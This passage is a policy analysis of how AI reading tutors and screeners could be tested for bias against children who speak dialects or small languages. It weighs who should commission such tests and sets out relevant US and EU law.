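The method needs no access to the company's code or data, so a district or a parent could use it. A tester could ask a science tutor "Why is the puddle frozen?" and "Why the puddle frozen?", then have teachers who see only the replies judge whether each is correct, clear and suited to the child's age. But questions rewritten into a dialect may combine its features in ways no child would, and they don't test speech. A tester should add real questions from pupils before drawing conclusions about a particular school.

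### Who could require a test

| Who | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Has the software, the recordings and the expertise | Has a commercial reason to publish only good results |
| A certifier | Can test many products in the same way | Usually depends on makers to volunteer and pay |
| A school district | Knows its pupils and can refuse to buy | Rarely has enough children or staff |
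| A state | Can recruit enough children and set terms for every contract | May already have endorsed the product |
| A regulator | Can impose duties on every seller | Acts slowly and may rely on the maker's own assessment |

States already review these products, but not necessarily by testing them. Amira Learning cites a 2024 review for Georgia in which its product came first, with 142.6 points out of 155. Technical adequacy accounted for only 20 of those points. The company says that state reviewers examine the same evidence it summarises in its own white paper. A state can review that evidence carefully without having its own listeners score any recordings.

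A state is probably best placed to commission the main test, and several states could share the cost, since Amira is also compulsory in Idaho and approved in several other states. An independent team should run the test, because a state that has required a product has reason to want a good result. Districts could then run smaller checks for serious local problems. New Mexico could require an independent test in its current search for assessments. A legislative working group there has already proposed a list of vetted tools and a model contract, according to Ortiz's brief.

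### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate what pupils have learned, including when the results steer their learning. This probably covers reading screeners and many tutors. Makers must use suitably representative data, check for possible biases and state how accurate the system is. For education, however, the Act generally lets makers assess their own compliance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Schools therefore can't assume that a product on sale today has met them.

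In the United States, no general federal law requires a bias test before a school buys an AI tutor. But the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 requires states and districts to take "appropriate action" to overcome language barriers. In *Castañeda v. Pickard* (1981), a federal appeals court held that a language programme must rest on sound educational theory, be carried out properly and show results after a fair trial. The court did not require proof that the school meant to discriminate. Families may therefore have a legal route that does not depend on the Department of Education's withdrawn rule on unequal effects.

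The act may protect some dialect speakers too. In 1979, a federal judge in Michigan applied it to children who spoke African American English and ordered the Ann Arbor district to help teachers take the dialect into account when teaching reading. No court seems to have applied the act to an AI tutor, so it is uncertain how far it would reach.

State law could be more specific. The New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 bill, listed English proficiency among the grounds of unlawful discrimination by AI. It did not count a developer's own testing for discrimination as unlawful discrimination, which would remove one reason for companies to avoid testing. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in 2025, asks governments and companies to ensure fairness for children, but it is not binding.

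### Small language communities

Requiring 111 children from every group would keep some tutors out of the communities with the fewest alternatives. The team behind the Bambara reading app tested its recogniser on 11 new children. Some languages don't have 111 pupils of the right age. A $20,000 test would also add $50 per child to the cost of a product with 400 users, compared with 20 cents for one with 100,000.

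But an exemption would leave these children with the least protection against a bad tutor. It makes more sense to match the test to the decision that depends on it. A practice app could start with a small published trial if a teacher listens regularly and the maker states which groups it has not tested. A screener that decides who gets extra teaching needs stronger evidence, and until that exists a person should decide.

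Small communities also have an advantage because testers may be able to record every child instead of using a sample to draw conclusions about the rest. If a language has only 60 pupils in the relevant grades, a tester can record all of them, with their parents' consent, and find out directly which children the tutor misjudges. The results would not predict precisely how the tutor would judge next year's class, but the school could act on them at once. A government or charity could pay for the scoring so that the cost does not fall on the smallest developers.
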